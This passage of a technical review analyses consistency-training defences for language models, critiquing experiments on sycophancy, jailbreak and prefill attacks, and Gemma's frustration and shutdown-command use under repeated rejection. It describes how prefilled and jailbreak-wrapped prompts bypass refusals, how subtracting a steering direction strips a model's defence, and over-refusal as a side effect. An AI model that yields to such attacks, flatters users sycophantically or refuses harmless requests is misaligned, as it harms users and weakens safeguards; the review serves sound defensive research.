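The researchers tried two harder versions on Qwen3-8B with ACT. In one, they left the inserted reasoning unfinished. The model continued it for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and refused in 95 percent of cases. In the other, they also supplied the first sentence of the undefended model's compliant answer, and the model still refused all 82 prompts. This version is very close to an ordinary prefill attack, so whether the inserted text is reasoning or an answer can't fully explain the difference from the earlier results.

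The two papers trained ACT on different pairs.

| | Gautam and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt in training | plain harmful request | plain harmful request |
| Wrapped prompt in training | same request with a prefilled reply | request rewritten as a jailbreak |
| Manipulating text relative to the matching positions | after them | before them |
| ACT loss at the start | zero, if correctly aligned | above zero |
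| Test | plain request with a prefilled reply | jailbreak with compliant reasoning inserted |

A jailbreak pair therefore has a difference in activations for ACT to correct, and the model learns to give the template tokens the same activations they have after a plain harmful request.

The causal mask makes prefills useless as training data for ACT, but it also prevents inserted reasoning from changing the states of the template tokens, which come earlier. Every later token can still attend to those states, so the information that the request is harmful remains available throughout the reasoning and the answer.

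Differences in training data also explain why BCT had opposite results in the two studies. Gautam and colleagues used it to train the model on prefilled answers, at the positions where the model had to learn to stop continuing them. Shah and colleagues used it to train the model on jailbreaks followed by good reasoning, then tested the model with bad reasoning.

Matching activations doesn't fully explain ACT's near-perfect refusal. If training succeeded completely, the template tokens after a jailbreak would have the same states as after a plain harmful request. But undefended Llama and Gemma already had those states on plain harmful requests, and the prefills that Gautam and colleagues used still worked.

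One possible explanation is that reasoning models already resist inserted text better. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger reasoning models somewhat resisted generic prefills but remained vulnerable to ones tailored to them. A useful control would give the undefended model a plain harmful request followed by the compliant reasoning. If it refused as often as the ACT model did, matching the clean states would be enough to explain the ACT model's refusals.

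If it complied, ACT must have changed more than the matched states. ACT changes attention weights that the model also uses to generate the reasoning and the answer, so training may have made the model respond more strongly to signs of a harmful request at later tokens. General over-caution would produce the same result, but Shah and colleagues did not test for it.

Training ACT on jailbreak pairs and testing it on the prefills from the other paper would show how far ACT's protection extends to prefilled answers. In the closest existing result, which is for MLPCT, Gautam and colleagues report that training Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy lowered the model's PAR on ClearHarm requests from 52 to 34 percent, even though the training data contained no prefills.

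That improvement depends on a doubtful baseline, the PAR of 52 percent reported for the untrained Gemma on ClearHarm. In the AdvBench test, 52 percent is the untrained Llama's PAR, and the untrained Gemma's is 36 percent. The two tests use different requests, so the match could be a coincidence. But if the figure was copied from Llama's results and Gemma's true baseline on ClearHarm is close to 36 percent, the sycophancy training made almost no difference.

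## Long conversations, where no clean counterpart exists

When a user keeps rejecting a model's answers, the pressure comes from the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. Most of this text has no equivalent in the clean prompt, which contains only the original question. Gautam and colleagues tested all four methods on Gemma 3 27B in conversations like this. BCT removed almost every sign of distress from the model's replies, while ACT, MLPCT and AttCT mostly made the signs stronger.

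### Twenty turns of rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) developed a shorter version of the test. They gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and requests from real users, then told each model two to seven times that its answer was wrong. Another language model scored every reply from 0, for no negative emotion, to 10, for a complete breakdown. The score describes a reply's wording and doesn't show that the model feels anything. More than 70 percent of Gemma 3 27B's eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with under 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

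The tendency seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues gave models the neutral opening of a reply to a puzzle and had them continue it. The raw version of Gemma introduced strong frustration 2 percent of the time and the assistant version 6 percent, while the assistant versions of two other model families never did. Training Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies lowered its rate of strongly negative replies from 35 to 0.3 percent. The researchers got the calm replies by adding reassuring text to the prompts and keeping the calmest conversations, then removed the reassurance before training.

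Gautam and colleagues extended the conversations to 20 turns. After each reply, the user sends a neutral message saying that the answer is wrong, whether or not it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each reply *y_t* a score *J*(*y_t*) on the same scale, and the average over a conversation of *T* turns is

$$\text{frustration score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(y_t)$$

The test used 25 open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 15 trick mathematics puzzles, with five conversations for each prompt or puzzle. In a further test, a system prompt told the model that it could end the conversation by writing a shutdown command. *Gemma Gets Help Mitigating Frustration and Self Deletion*, an earlier post by Neil Shah about this experiment, reports a control in which the user accepted the answers and moved on. The untrained model almost never wrote the command in that control,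 so the rejections must have prompted the model to write it. Insults produced no more frustration than neutral messages.

### Results after training

For BCT, the researchers collected 1,868 replies with scores of at least 5 and kept the conversation that led to each. The target was a calm answer the starting model gave to the question alone. Gemini Flash rewrote some of these answers to fit the conversation's tone. The representation-level methods used 1,985 pairs, and their loss covered the question, the model's latest reply and the latest rejection, a median of 612 tokens in total. The researchers also trained a control model on 1,868 ordinary instructions without a consistency loss.

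| Measure | Before training | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed replies at turn 20, open-ended prompts (%) | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Highly distressed replies at turn 20, puzzles (%) | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Frustration score, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |
| Shutdown command by turn 20, open-ended prompts (%) | 42 | 18 | 2 | 45 | 37 | 32 |
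| Shutdown command by turn 20, puzzles (%) | 47 | 9 | 0 | 39 | 43 | 36 |

On open-ended prompts, the three representation-level methods raised the share of highly distressed replies by 22 to 27 percentage points. On puzzles, this share was already close to its maximum and hardly changed, but the average distress score rose, so the model's replies became distressed earlier in the conversation.

The shutdown results are less clear. According to the paper's text, the three methods match or exceed the untrained model's shutdown rate, but the rates in its table are lower in five of six cases. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance. The methods made the replies sound more distressed, but there is no good evidence that they made the model more likely to end the conversation.

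A low learning rate seemed the most plausible reason for BCT's failure against sycophancy, but it can't explain it alone. BCT succeeded here at a rate that Neil Shah gives as 0.000005, barely higher than the 0.000003 in the sycophancy ablations. The training data may matter more. Every pair in this experiment came from a conversation that had produced a distressed reply, and the target was a full written answer, so BCT had many wrong tokens to correct. On the sycophancy data, the model often gave its clean answer even to the manipulated prompt.

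### The effect of fine-tuning itself

The control model's rate of distressed replies on open-ended prompts rose by 16 points, although its training data contained no rejections. That is about 60 to 70 percent of the increase under the representation-level methods, so much of the worsening may come from fine-tuning itself. The remaining gap of 6 to 11 points between the control and the three methods is not very reliable because there were only 25 prompts.

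The puzzle results suggest the opposite, since the control nearly halved the rate and the three methods did not. Gautam and colleagues think instruction tuning makes the model more confident, which helps if the question has one correct answer and otherwise makes things worse. But the control was trained on written answers, unlike ACT and MLPCT, so it may not reproduce their side effects. A closer control would apply the ACT loss to conversations in which the user accepts the answers.

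The untrained model's rate is also uncertain. In an earlier run by Neil Shah with 50 open-ended prompts, 78 percent of its replies at turn 20 were highly distressed, the same rate the control model later showed. The model could end the conversation in that run, and the figure covers only conversations that reached turn 20. Still, changing the prompts and setup can evidently move the rate as much as the control training did.

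### Tokens with nothing to match

The researchers give two reasons why the representation-level methods failed. One is that the matching window includes the latest reply and the latest rejection, which don't exist in the clean prompt. If the question has 60 tokens, these make up about 550 of the window's 612 tokens. They argue that the target is therefore underdetermined, because many different activations satisfy the loss and none of them corresponds specifically to a calm reply.

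Limiting the window to the question would not have worked. The question comes before all the rejections, so the loss would start at zero, as it does for prefills.

It is unclear what the program used as the reference for the unmatched tokens. The possibilities would have different effects.

| Treatment of unmatched tokens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| skip them | the only useful signal comes from the few template tokens after the last rejection |
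| pair them with other tokens of the clean prompt | the model learns to represent one word as if it were another |
| run the starting model on the same conversation | the loss starts at zero and preserves the states that lead to distress |

The researchers report that the losses fell smoothly during training, so they cannot have been zero throughout. That rules out the last option but not the other two. If the program paired unrelated tokens, "underdetermined" is the wrong description, because the squared distance to a fixed state has exactly one minimum, and the model would be trained toward a specific but wrong target. If the program skipped the tokens, the loss would constrain the model only weakly, which could explain why training didn't help but not why it did harm.

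The window also leaves out most of the conversation. By turn 20, the user has rejected 19 answers, but the window covers only the latest rejection. The tokens of the next reply can still attend to the other 18, so those rejections could influence the reply even if the activations within the window matched perfectly.

An experiment by Neil Shah suggests that the earlier rejections matter. He took conversations in which the model had become frustrated by turn 5 or 10 and rewrote all its earlier replies in calm language, but kept the rejections. When the conversations resumed, the frustration score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. The model therefore doesn't need to read its own distressed replies to produce new ones. Matching the internal states of its latest reply is unlikely to help much if the model can still read the rejections.

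The missing counterparts also don't seem to be the only cause of the harm. Training Gemma with MLPCT on sycophancy prompts, where the question's tokens do have counterparts, raised its frustration score on the puzzles from 4.50 to 5.91, while training it on the rejection conversations raised the score to 5.87. This comparison is based on one run of each.

### A distance that treats every coordinate alike

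The researchers' other reason is that ACT's squared distance gives every coordinate the same weight. If only a few coordinates carry the frustration, the loss may mostly penalise differences in the rest. The researchers cite interpretability research from Anthropic, which found that a few directions in a model's residual stream represent desperation and calm, and that these affect its behaviour.

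How much this matters depends on the size of the differences. Suppose the residual stream has 5,000 coordinates and 10 of them encode the frustration. If the clean and wrapped states differ by 1 in every coordinate, those 10 contribute 0.2 percent of the squared distance, and training could remove nearly all the loss without changing them. If those 10 instead differ by 20, they contribute 4,000 of 8,990, or 44 percent, and the loss would strongly penalize those differences. The paper doesn't report these differences for Gemma.

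ACT nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers in the same model despite equal weighting. Equal weighting could be the problem here only if frustration depends on smaller differences than sycophancy does, or if the poor window prevents the loss from falling far enough. It also doesn't explain well why AttCT failed in much the same way, because attention patterns don't contain the coordinates of the residual stream. Whether it explains MLPCT's results is hard to judge, because the description of this experiment places MLPCT's loss on the residual stream after the MLP block instead of on the hidden state inside it.

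Four ACT runs could tell the two explanations apart. Two would use the existing window, and two only the template tokens just before the model's next reply. Those tokens also exist in the clean prompt, and a loss limited to them worked against jailbreaks in reasoning models.

| | All coordinates count equally | Only directions linked to frustration count |
|---|---|---|
| 612-token window | already tested, no benefit | success here would point to the distance |
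| closing template tokens | success here would point to the window | success only here would mean that both matter |

The researchers would first need to find the relevant directions in Gemma. This seems feasible, since Soligo and colleagues could detect negative emotion in Gemma's internal states and report that DPO reduced it both there and in the replies. If all four runs failed, the most likely cause would be the remaining route by which the earlier rejections can affect the reply. A further run could then use as its reference an equally long conversation in which the user accepts every answer, and compare many more positions.

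### Transfer between threats

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one manipulation helps against others. They chose three strong runs on Gemma 3 27B and tested each on all four threats. The first column of results is the share of the original bias rate that remains. The ASR and the prefill attack rate (PAR) are percentages.

| Training data and method | Bias rate ratio | ASR on ClearHarm, as labelled | Frustration score | PAR |
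|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 49 | 4.50 | 52 |
| sycophancy, MLPCT | 0.04 | 47 | 5.91 | 34 |
| jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 51 | 0.81 | 34 |
| repeated rejection, BCT | 0.94 | 87 | 0.54 | 40 |

MLPCT trained on sycophancy made frustration worse. All three runs seem to improve resistance to prefills, but the baseline of 52 percent is doubtful. If it should be 36 percent, as in the main prefill test, these gains mostly or entirely disappear.

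The paper doesn't discuss a larger transfer. BCT on jailbreak prompts, with no rejections in its data, lowered the frustration score to 0.81, almost as far as BCT on the rejection conversations did. The instruction-tuned control's score fell only to 3.20, so more fine-tuning on ordinary text doesn't explain the drop. The model may become calmer whenever it trains on its own answers to single prompts. Training it on those answers without any wrapper, as Chua and colleagues did for their control, would test this. Alternatively, a model trained on refusals may calmly decline to continue the conversation, which would also score low, but the paper doesn't describe the replies.

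BCT on rejection conversations had mixed effects on persona attacks. With biographical facts before the question, the average alignment score for five harmful personas rose from 52.6 to 62.5. With the same facts after the question, it fell from 77.8 to 48.0, while the control fell to 67.8. The researchers suggest that the model learned to cooperate calmly with a user who pushes, and that facts after the question work like an instruction to play a role. But Neil Shah reports no significant change for facts after the question.

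The same training raised the bias rate by 14.4 points on prompts that contain a misleading argument. Calm engagement is a good response to an empty rejection, but it may lead the model to take a bad argument too seriously.

### Two readings of the refusal figures

The paper describes the 87 percent for ClearHarm in the transfer table in two contradictory ways. The main text says that BCT on rejection conversations raises the attack success rate from 49 to 87 percent, which would make the model far less safe. Gautam and colleagues repeat this in their post and explain that staying calm and engaged is the wrong response to a dangerous request. The appendix describes the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, which would make it far safer. Neil Shah also reports them as refusals.

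The 87 percent is more likely a refusal rate than an attack success rate (ASR). The 51 percent for BCT on jailbreaks in the transfer table matches that model's ASR on ClearHarm in the detailed jailbreak results, so that column contains ASRs. The 87 percent comes from a separate test on 179 requests, and the appendix labels all of that test's results as refusals. Someone probably copied a refusal rate into the ASR column. The mistake would have been easy to miss because the untrained model refused about half of the requests, so its refusal rate and ASR are nearly equal. The correct ASR after training would then be about 13 percent.

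But the other reading could still be right. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations can weaken refusals, and the persona results after the question also suggest a more compliant model. Checking a sample of the 179 replies would show which reading is correct. Gautam and colleagues give no figures in the abstract of the workshop version, and no corrected version appears to be available as of October 2026.

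The answer also decides whether the representation-level methods weakened refusal in this experiment. The appendix gives these figures.

| | Before training | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm, labelled as requests refused (%) | 49 | 65 | 87 | 34 | 39 | 36 |

If the label is right, the three methods reduced refusals by 10 to 15 points and BCT raised them by 38, though the control accounts for 16 of those 38 points. If the numbers are instead attack success rates, the three methods made the model safer and BCT made it less safe. The change under ACT is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance under either reading. Even if BCT did raise refusals, there was no test on harmless requests, so we can't tell how much of the increase is over-refusal.

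### Capability scores

Gautam and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that none of the methods measurably reduced capability. MMLU scores are percent accuracy, and MT-Bench rates answers in short conversations on a scale up to 10.

| | Before training | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.6 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| MT-Bench | 9.48 | 9.56 | 9.10 | 9.26 | 9.16 | 9.20 |

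The representation-level methods lost 3.7 to 4.3 points on MMLU, although according to the appendix all the trained models stayed within 3 points of the starting model. The range in the main text is 0.02 percent, which would be wrong even if it meant 2 points. On MT-Bench, according to the appendix, the starting model scored about 9.0 and the trained models scored the same or higher. In the table, however, the starting model scored 9.48 and only the control scored higher.

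The size of the MMLU drop is uncertain. The 78.6 figure comes from Google's model card, and the researchers may not have measured it with their own setup, so different testing methods could account for part of the drop. The control's score fell by 3.8 points, so the matching losses apparently added little to the drop from fine-tuning. BCT scored about 3 points higher than the control and the representation-level methods.

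BCT had the lowest MT-Bench score, possibly because of its training targets. The model learns to give the answer it would have given to the question alone, however often the user rejects it. In one example from Neil Shah, the trained model calmly repeats the correct solution to a puzzle after 13 rejections. The same training would also teach it to repeat a wrong first answer. The experiment used only empty rejections, so it doesn't show whether the model can still correct an error when the user is right.

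## What the training changes inside the model

Irpan and colleagues concluded that ACT and BCT work differently, although the two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in their experiments. They trained Gemma 3 4B with each method and tracked both losses during training. Training with ACT reduced the distance between the wrapped and clean activations but hardly changed BCT's cross-entropy loss. Training with BCT reduced the cross-entropy loss, while the distance between the activations grew.

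The growing distance doesn't necessarily mean that a BCT model treats the two prompts more differently than before. The researchers describe the plot as showing each method's effect on the other's loss, and ACT's loss compares the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the starting model's activations on the clean prompt. The distance therefore includes any general drift caused by fine-tuning.

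| | Clean state | Wrapped state | Squared gap between the two | Squared distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After training | 9 | 9 | 0 | 25 |

Here the BCT model no longer distinguishes the prompts, yet ACT's loss has risen from 4 to 25. Comparing the BCT model's own activations on the two prompts would distinguish drift from a real difference in how it represents them.

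The cross-entropy result has a similar weakness. If a stored answer has 100 tokens and only one depends on the user's suggestion, correcting that token might lower its loss from 3 to 0.1. The answer's average loss would fall by only 0.029, which is easy to miss on a plot.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same model with all four methods and two random seeds. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mainly reduced its own loss. This suggested that the three representation-level methods make a common change to the model, so the researchers looked for it in the activations.

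### Training directions

They ran the starting model and each trained version of Gemma 3 4B on the same 300 sycophancy prompts. At the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the answer letter, they recorded the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The training direction of method *m* at component *c* is the average change from the starting model:

$$\Delta_{m,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{trained}}(x_i) - h_{\text{start}}(x_i)\big)$$

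The two states *h* come from component *c* of the trained model and the starting model, both reading the *i*-th of *N* prompts.

If two methods change the activations in the same way, their directions have a cosine near 1. Each direction in this model has 2,560 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

The researchers used two controls. One was a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without a consistency loss, to show what fine-tuning does by itself. The other was a random vector with the same length as the average real shift, to show what any disturbance of that size does.

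In layer 13, the average cosine between the directions of ACT, MLPCT and AttCT was about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The instruction-tuned control's direction was much less similar to theirs. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs in layer 13 and partly opposed at the MLP output of layer 28, where the cosines were between −0.22 and −0.45.

The researchers also added each direction to the starting model's activations and recorded the downstream changes. The directions from the three representation-level methods produced similar changes. Neither the random vector nor the control's direction produced changes like these.

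The agreement between the three methods is solid, but their losses make it likely. All three take their targets from the starting model's run on the clean prompt, and a model that reproduced that run's states exactly at every matching token would minimise all three. Its training direction on wrapped prompts would be

$$\Delta^{\text{ideal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{start}}(x_{i,\text{clean}}) - h_{\text{start}}(x_{i,\text{wrapped}})\big)$$

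which depends only on the starting model. Three methods that each came close to this solution would have similar directions even if they changed the weights in quite different ways. The paper doesn't compare the measured directions with this difference. If they matched, the "shared pathway" would simply be the removal of the wrapper's effect.

BCT's separate direction is harder to interpret because BCT left this model's bias rate almost unchanged in the five-model comparison. If the analysis used that trained model, it compared three methods that had reduced the bias with one that had barely reduced it. This would also explain why, when the researchers steered the model with each direction at layer 28, BCT's effects on individual answers were opposite to those of the other methods.

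The evidence from Irpan and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since their BCT run did make the same model less sycophantic. So BCT probably does make a different internal change, but the direction of that change when BCT works is still unknown. Repeating the comparison with a BCT model that resists sycophancy would show it.

Gautam and colleagues also claim that the three methods share a single linear pathway. They tested whether a linear formula could predict the change in layer 13's MLP output from the change in its attention output, fitting the formula to 96 examples from 32 prompts and three methods. They report a strong fit for the representation-level methods, compared with an *R*² of 0.20 for the instruction-tuned control, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

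With 2,560 inputs and only 96 examples, an unrestricted linear formula can usually fit any data perfectly. The researchers used ridge regression, which limits this by penalising large coefficients, but the paper doesn't mention testing the formula on new prompts. Unless they rescaled the data, the penalty also makes the fit worse when the changes are small, as they may well be in the control. The control's low *R*² could therefore be due to small changes rather than a missing pathway.

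### Blocking the shift

To find out how these directions affect the answer, Gautam and colleagues ran the starting model three times on each of 32 prompts:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its margin, the amount by which it favoured the correct answer over the suggested one.
2. They added a training direction at one point in the network, and recorded the new margin and the resulting change in the residual stream at each later layer.
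3. They added the direction again but subtracted the recorded change at one later layer.

The share of the effect that the subtraction removes is

$$\text{mediated fraction} = \frac{\overline{\Delta}_{\text{added}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{blocked}}}{\overline{\Delta}_{\text{added}}}$$

Each Δ is the average change in the margin compared with the normal run. If adding the direction raises the margin by 4 points and the subtraction brings the rise down to 0, the fraction is (4 − 0)/4 = 1. The researchers tried the subtraction at seven layers, from 14 to 32. For all four methods, subtracting at an intermediate layer removed essentially all of the original effect wherever that effect was large enough to measure reliably. They conclude that the residual stream carries the effect, and that BCT uses the same route as the other three methods.

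The architecture seems to guarantee this result. If the researchers added the direction only at the last prompt token, where they say they worked, it could not change any other token's states. Layers pass information forward only through the residual stream, so subtracting the exact change restores the state that the token had in the normal run, and every later layer computes what it would have computed anyway. The fraction would then be 1 for any vector, including a random one, and BCT giving the same result would not be evidence that it has anything in common with the other methods.

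### Patching one activation

The patching test is more informative. Gautam and colleagues copied one activation from a trained model into the starting model while both read the same wrapped prompt, whereas Irpan and colleagues had copied clean states into a run on the wrapped prompt. Gautam and colleagues used only prompts on which the starting model gave the suggested wrong answer and the trained model answered correctly. Copying ACT's residual stream at layer 26 made the starting model answer 78 percent of these prompts correctly. Patches from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT worked best between layers 22 and 32, and patches in early layers had little effect.

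The state at one token in one layer can evidently carry most of the correction, but this doesn't show where training changed the model. The model predicts its answer from the last prompt token, so copying that token's state after the final layer would copy the answer and succeed every time. The paper's main text calls layer 26 a middle layer, but it is about three quarters of the way through Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, and the state there may already contain most of the decision. The same test would probably give a high figure for any training that changes the answer.

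The selection of prompts also affects what the 78 percent means. On these prompts the starting model scores 0 by definition and the trained model scores 100, so the figure measures how much of that gain the patch recovers. It doesn't measure whether the patch would spoil answers that the starting model already got right.

Patches from the BCT model had little effect. If that model still followed the user's suggestion, it had no correction to pass on.

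### Combining methods

If ACT, MLPCT and AttCT make nearly the same change, combining two of them should add little. Gautam and colleagues combined two representation-level methods on each of three models and got no further improvement on MMLU. The table gives the results on the other two sycophancy tests. The first number in each cell is the bias rate on the held-out set, and the second is how often the model agreed with the user on Anthropic's questions, both in percent.

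| Model | First method alone | Second method alone | Alternating | First, then second | Second, then first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (ACT, AttCT) | 2.1 / 76.0 | 0.9 / 79.4 | 2.6 / 78.4 | 1.3 / 80.6 | 1.3 / 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (AttCT, MLPCT) | 0.5 / 90.2 | 2.5 / 88.8 | −0.7 / 90.6 | −1.7 / 91.0 | −1.5 / 91.6 |
| Qwen3 4B (ACT, MLPCT) | 1.5 / 74.4 | 4.1 / 79.7 | −0.1 / 81.6 | 0.0 / 81.6 | −0.4 / 82.1 |

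On the held-out set, the single methods left almost nothing to correct. Anthropic's questions left much more room for improvement, but eight of the nine combinations did worse there than either of their two methods alone. The gap was largest in Qwen3 4B, where ACT alone lowered agreement with users by 13 points and the combinations with MLPCT lowered it by only about 6. A shared direction can explain why combining the methods didn't help, but not why it made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the two objectives interfere with each other, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that each reduces the other's loss.

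Pairing BCT with a representation-level method would be more promising, because the two seem to make different changes. Gautam and colleagues suggest this combination in their discussion but didn't include it in their sycophancy experiments. In other experiments, combining ACT with BCT against jailbreaks did not do clearly better than BCT alone. Nor did combining MLPCT with BCT against prefills, though BCT alone had left nothing to improve there. For reasoning models, Shah and colleagues propose using ACT to correct the states before the reasoning begins and an output-level method to improve the reasoning itself. They leave the experiment to future work.

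### Attention to the wrapper

AttCT is based on the idea that a wrapper works by drawing attention away from the request, which Gautam and colleagues call wrapper leakage. If wrapper leakage explains jailbreaks, attention should shift more when the model complies than when it refuses.

Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B found no such difference. The jailbreak wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Neither changes in the heads' internal vectors nor how widely each head spread its attention separated compliance from refusal. The evidence is most limited for Mistral, with 32 requests, compared with 130 for Llama and 198 for Qwen.

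The experiment shows that the size of the attention shift doesn't predict whether an attack succeeds, so the rationale for matching attention remains unconfirmed. Attention could still play a role. A wrapper might shift attention equally in every case but succeed only with requests that the model was already less inclined to refuse, and preventing the shift could then prevent those attacks.

Mild changes to attention heads' scores or output had little reliable effect on compliance, even in heads that turned out to be important. Completely removing the output of the most important heads reduced compliance much more. The model still followed harmless instructions almost as often, so it hadn't started refusing everything.

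Some heads therefore contribute to successful jailbreaks, but removing a head's output removes both the effect of its attention pattern and the information it copies from the tokens it attends to. AttCT constrains only the attention pattern. If the copied information is what matters, a loss on the residual stream or on the heads' output would address it more directly, although the output loss that the researchers tried for AttCT was unstable.

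In another experiment, researchers held the prompt fixed and sampled 100 replies from each of three models with moderate randomness. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th tokens of the reply to predict whether the model would comply. The classifier worked well for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and less well for Mistral 7B, whose replies were unevenly divided between the two outcomes.

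Because the prompt was the same every time, the model's internal states and attention patterns over it were also the same. Any difference between the replies must have started with a randomly chosen token in the reply. By the tenth token, a reply may already have contained an apology or an agreement, so the classifier could have based its prediction of the model's decision on words the model had already written.

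None of this explains why AttCT more than halved the attack success rate of the Gemma 3 models on two benchmarks. The leakage test did not include those models. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both experiments, and AttCT lowered its attack success rate by only 2 to 4 points. Attention might matter more in Gemma than in Llama, or AttCT might work for another reason, such as the change in the residual stream that it shares with ACT. Repeating the leakage test on Gemma before and after AttCT would help distinguish between these explanations.

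### The direction that ACT adds against jailbreaks

Shah and colleagues looked for a training direction in reasoning models defended against jailbreaks. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the ACT model's states and the starting model's states at the template tokens, then scaled the result to length one:

$$d_{\text{ACT}}[\ell] = \mathrm{normalize}\Big(\mathbb{E}_i\big[h_{\text{ACT}}[\ell, t_i] - h_{\text{base}}[\ell, t_i]\big]\Big)$$

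Here ℓ is the layer, and the average runs over the training jailbreaks *i* and the matching positions *t_i*. The researchers then steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple α of this direction in later layers as they generated replies. If the direction contains the defence, adding it should make the starting model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it should make the ACT model comply. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

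| Model | Strength α | Starting model plus direction, jailbreaks | ACT model minus direction, jailbreaks | Starting model plus direction, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| | 5 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| | 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| | 20 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4 | 5.1 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7 | 98.0 | 5.1 |
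| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2 | unusable | unusable |

On Qwen3-8B, the two models nearly swap behaviour at a strength of 10. Adding the direction at this strength makes the starting model refuse every jailbreak, but also 21 percent of harmless prompts. At a strength of 5, it refuses 61 percent of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so the direction can separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts to some extent.

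Results are more mixed for the smaller Qwen model. At a strength of 10, subtracting the direction removes the defence almost completely, but adding it hardly increases refusals in the starting model. The strength needed to produce refusals also makes the model refuse 56 percent of harmless prompts.

The result held only partly on the other three models. Subtracting the direction from Gemma-4-E4B left its defence intact, and stronger steering made its output break down. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the direction produced real refusals, but the outputs in the other two tests failed the researchers' inspection.

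Phi-4-reasoning gave many empty replies, which appear as compliance in the table because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a standard phrase such as an apology. They read a sample of the other replies and confirmed that the steered model provided harmful content. The researchers write in the abstract that the direction controls refusal "on reasoning models", but the evidence for control in both directions is clear only for the two Qwen models.

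We also can't tell how the size of the steering compares with the shift ACT produces, because the paper doesn't report the length of the average shift before scaling. A strength of 10 could be close to the trained shift or several times larger. Steering several layers at once adds to the uncertainty, because the changes accumulate in the residual stream. False refusals at high strengths may occur because steering moves the activations further than training did.

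Shah and colleagues suggest that steering might lead to a defence without training, but their steering direction comes from a trained ACT model. If ACT moves the wrapped states towards the clean ones as intended, the difference between those states in the starting model should give nearly the same direction. A developer could compute that difference without training. Comparing it with the ACT direction would also test whether ACT has the effect its loss is designed to produce.

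### Indifference or a tendency to refuse

ACT's stated aim is to make the model treat a disguised request like a plain one. But a model that refuses any request in an elaborate framing could also have a low loss on jailbreaks, and it behaves like the intended model on most prompts.

| Prompt | Model indifferent to the wrapper | Model that refuses elaborate framings |
|---|---|---|
| plain harmful request | refuses | refuses |
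| disguised harmful request | refuses | refuses |
| plain harmless request | answers | answers |
| harmless request in the same framing | answers | refuses |

Only the fourth row separates the two models, and neither the training data nor the tests of Shah and colleagues include it.

Suggested answers are easier to interpret because the clean behaviour is an answer that varies from question to question. On these questions, Gemma 3 4B seems to have learned to ignore the suggestion rather than contradict the user. A model with a habit of contradicting the user would choose the suggested wrong answer less often than it does without a suggestion. Gemma 3 4B gets about 42 percent of plain MMLU questions wrong, so this habit would lower its bias rate to roughly −14 percent if its errors were evenly spread. After ACT, the rate was 0.1 percent.

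There is also some evidence that models that answer without reasoning first become insensitive to jailbreak wrappers. In the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, ACT stopped about four fifths of the ClearHarm attacks that had succeeded against Gemma 2 27B before training. The model still answered WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble jailbreaks in style, about as often as before. If it had learned to refuse elaborate framings in general, it would have answered fewer of them. However, the test had only 105 such requests, and ACT was a much weaker defence on Gemma 3 and Gemini.

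The steering results can't show whether reasoning models learned to ignore the wrappers or just to refuse more, because averaging hides the part of the change that would distinguish the two. For example, undoing one wrapper might require a shift of (5, 3) and undoing another (5, −3), where the first number makes refusal more likely and the second cancels something specific to the wrapper. The average is (5, 0), which only makes refusal more likely. An ACT model that had learned to ignore wrappers completely could therefore still have a training direction that looks like a pure tendency to refuse.

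ACT's choice of tokens suggests that it may transfer the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares a model's states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. States at the first position cluster by whether the request is harmful, and states at the second cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing these template tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 8B, and from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2 7B.

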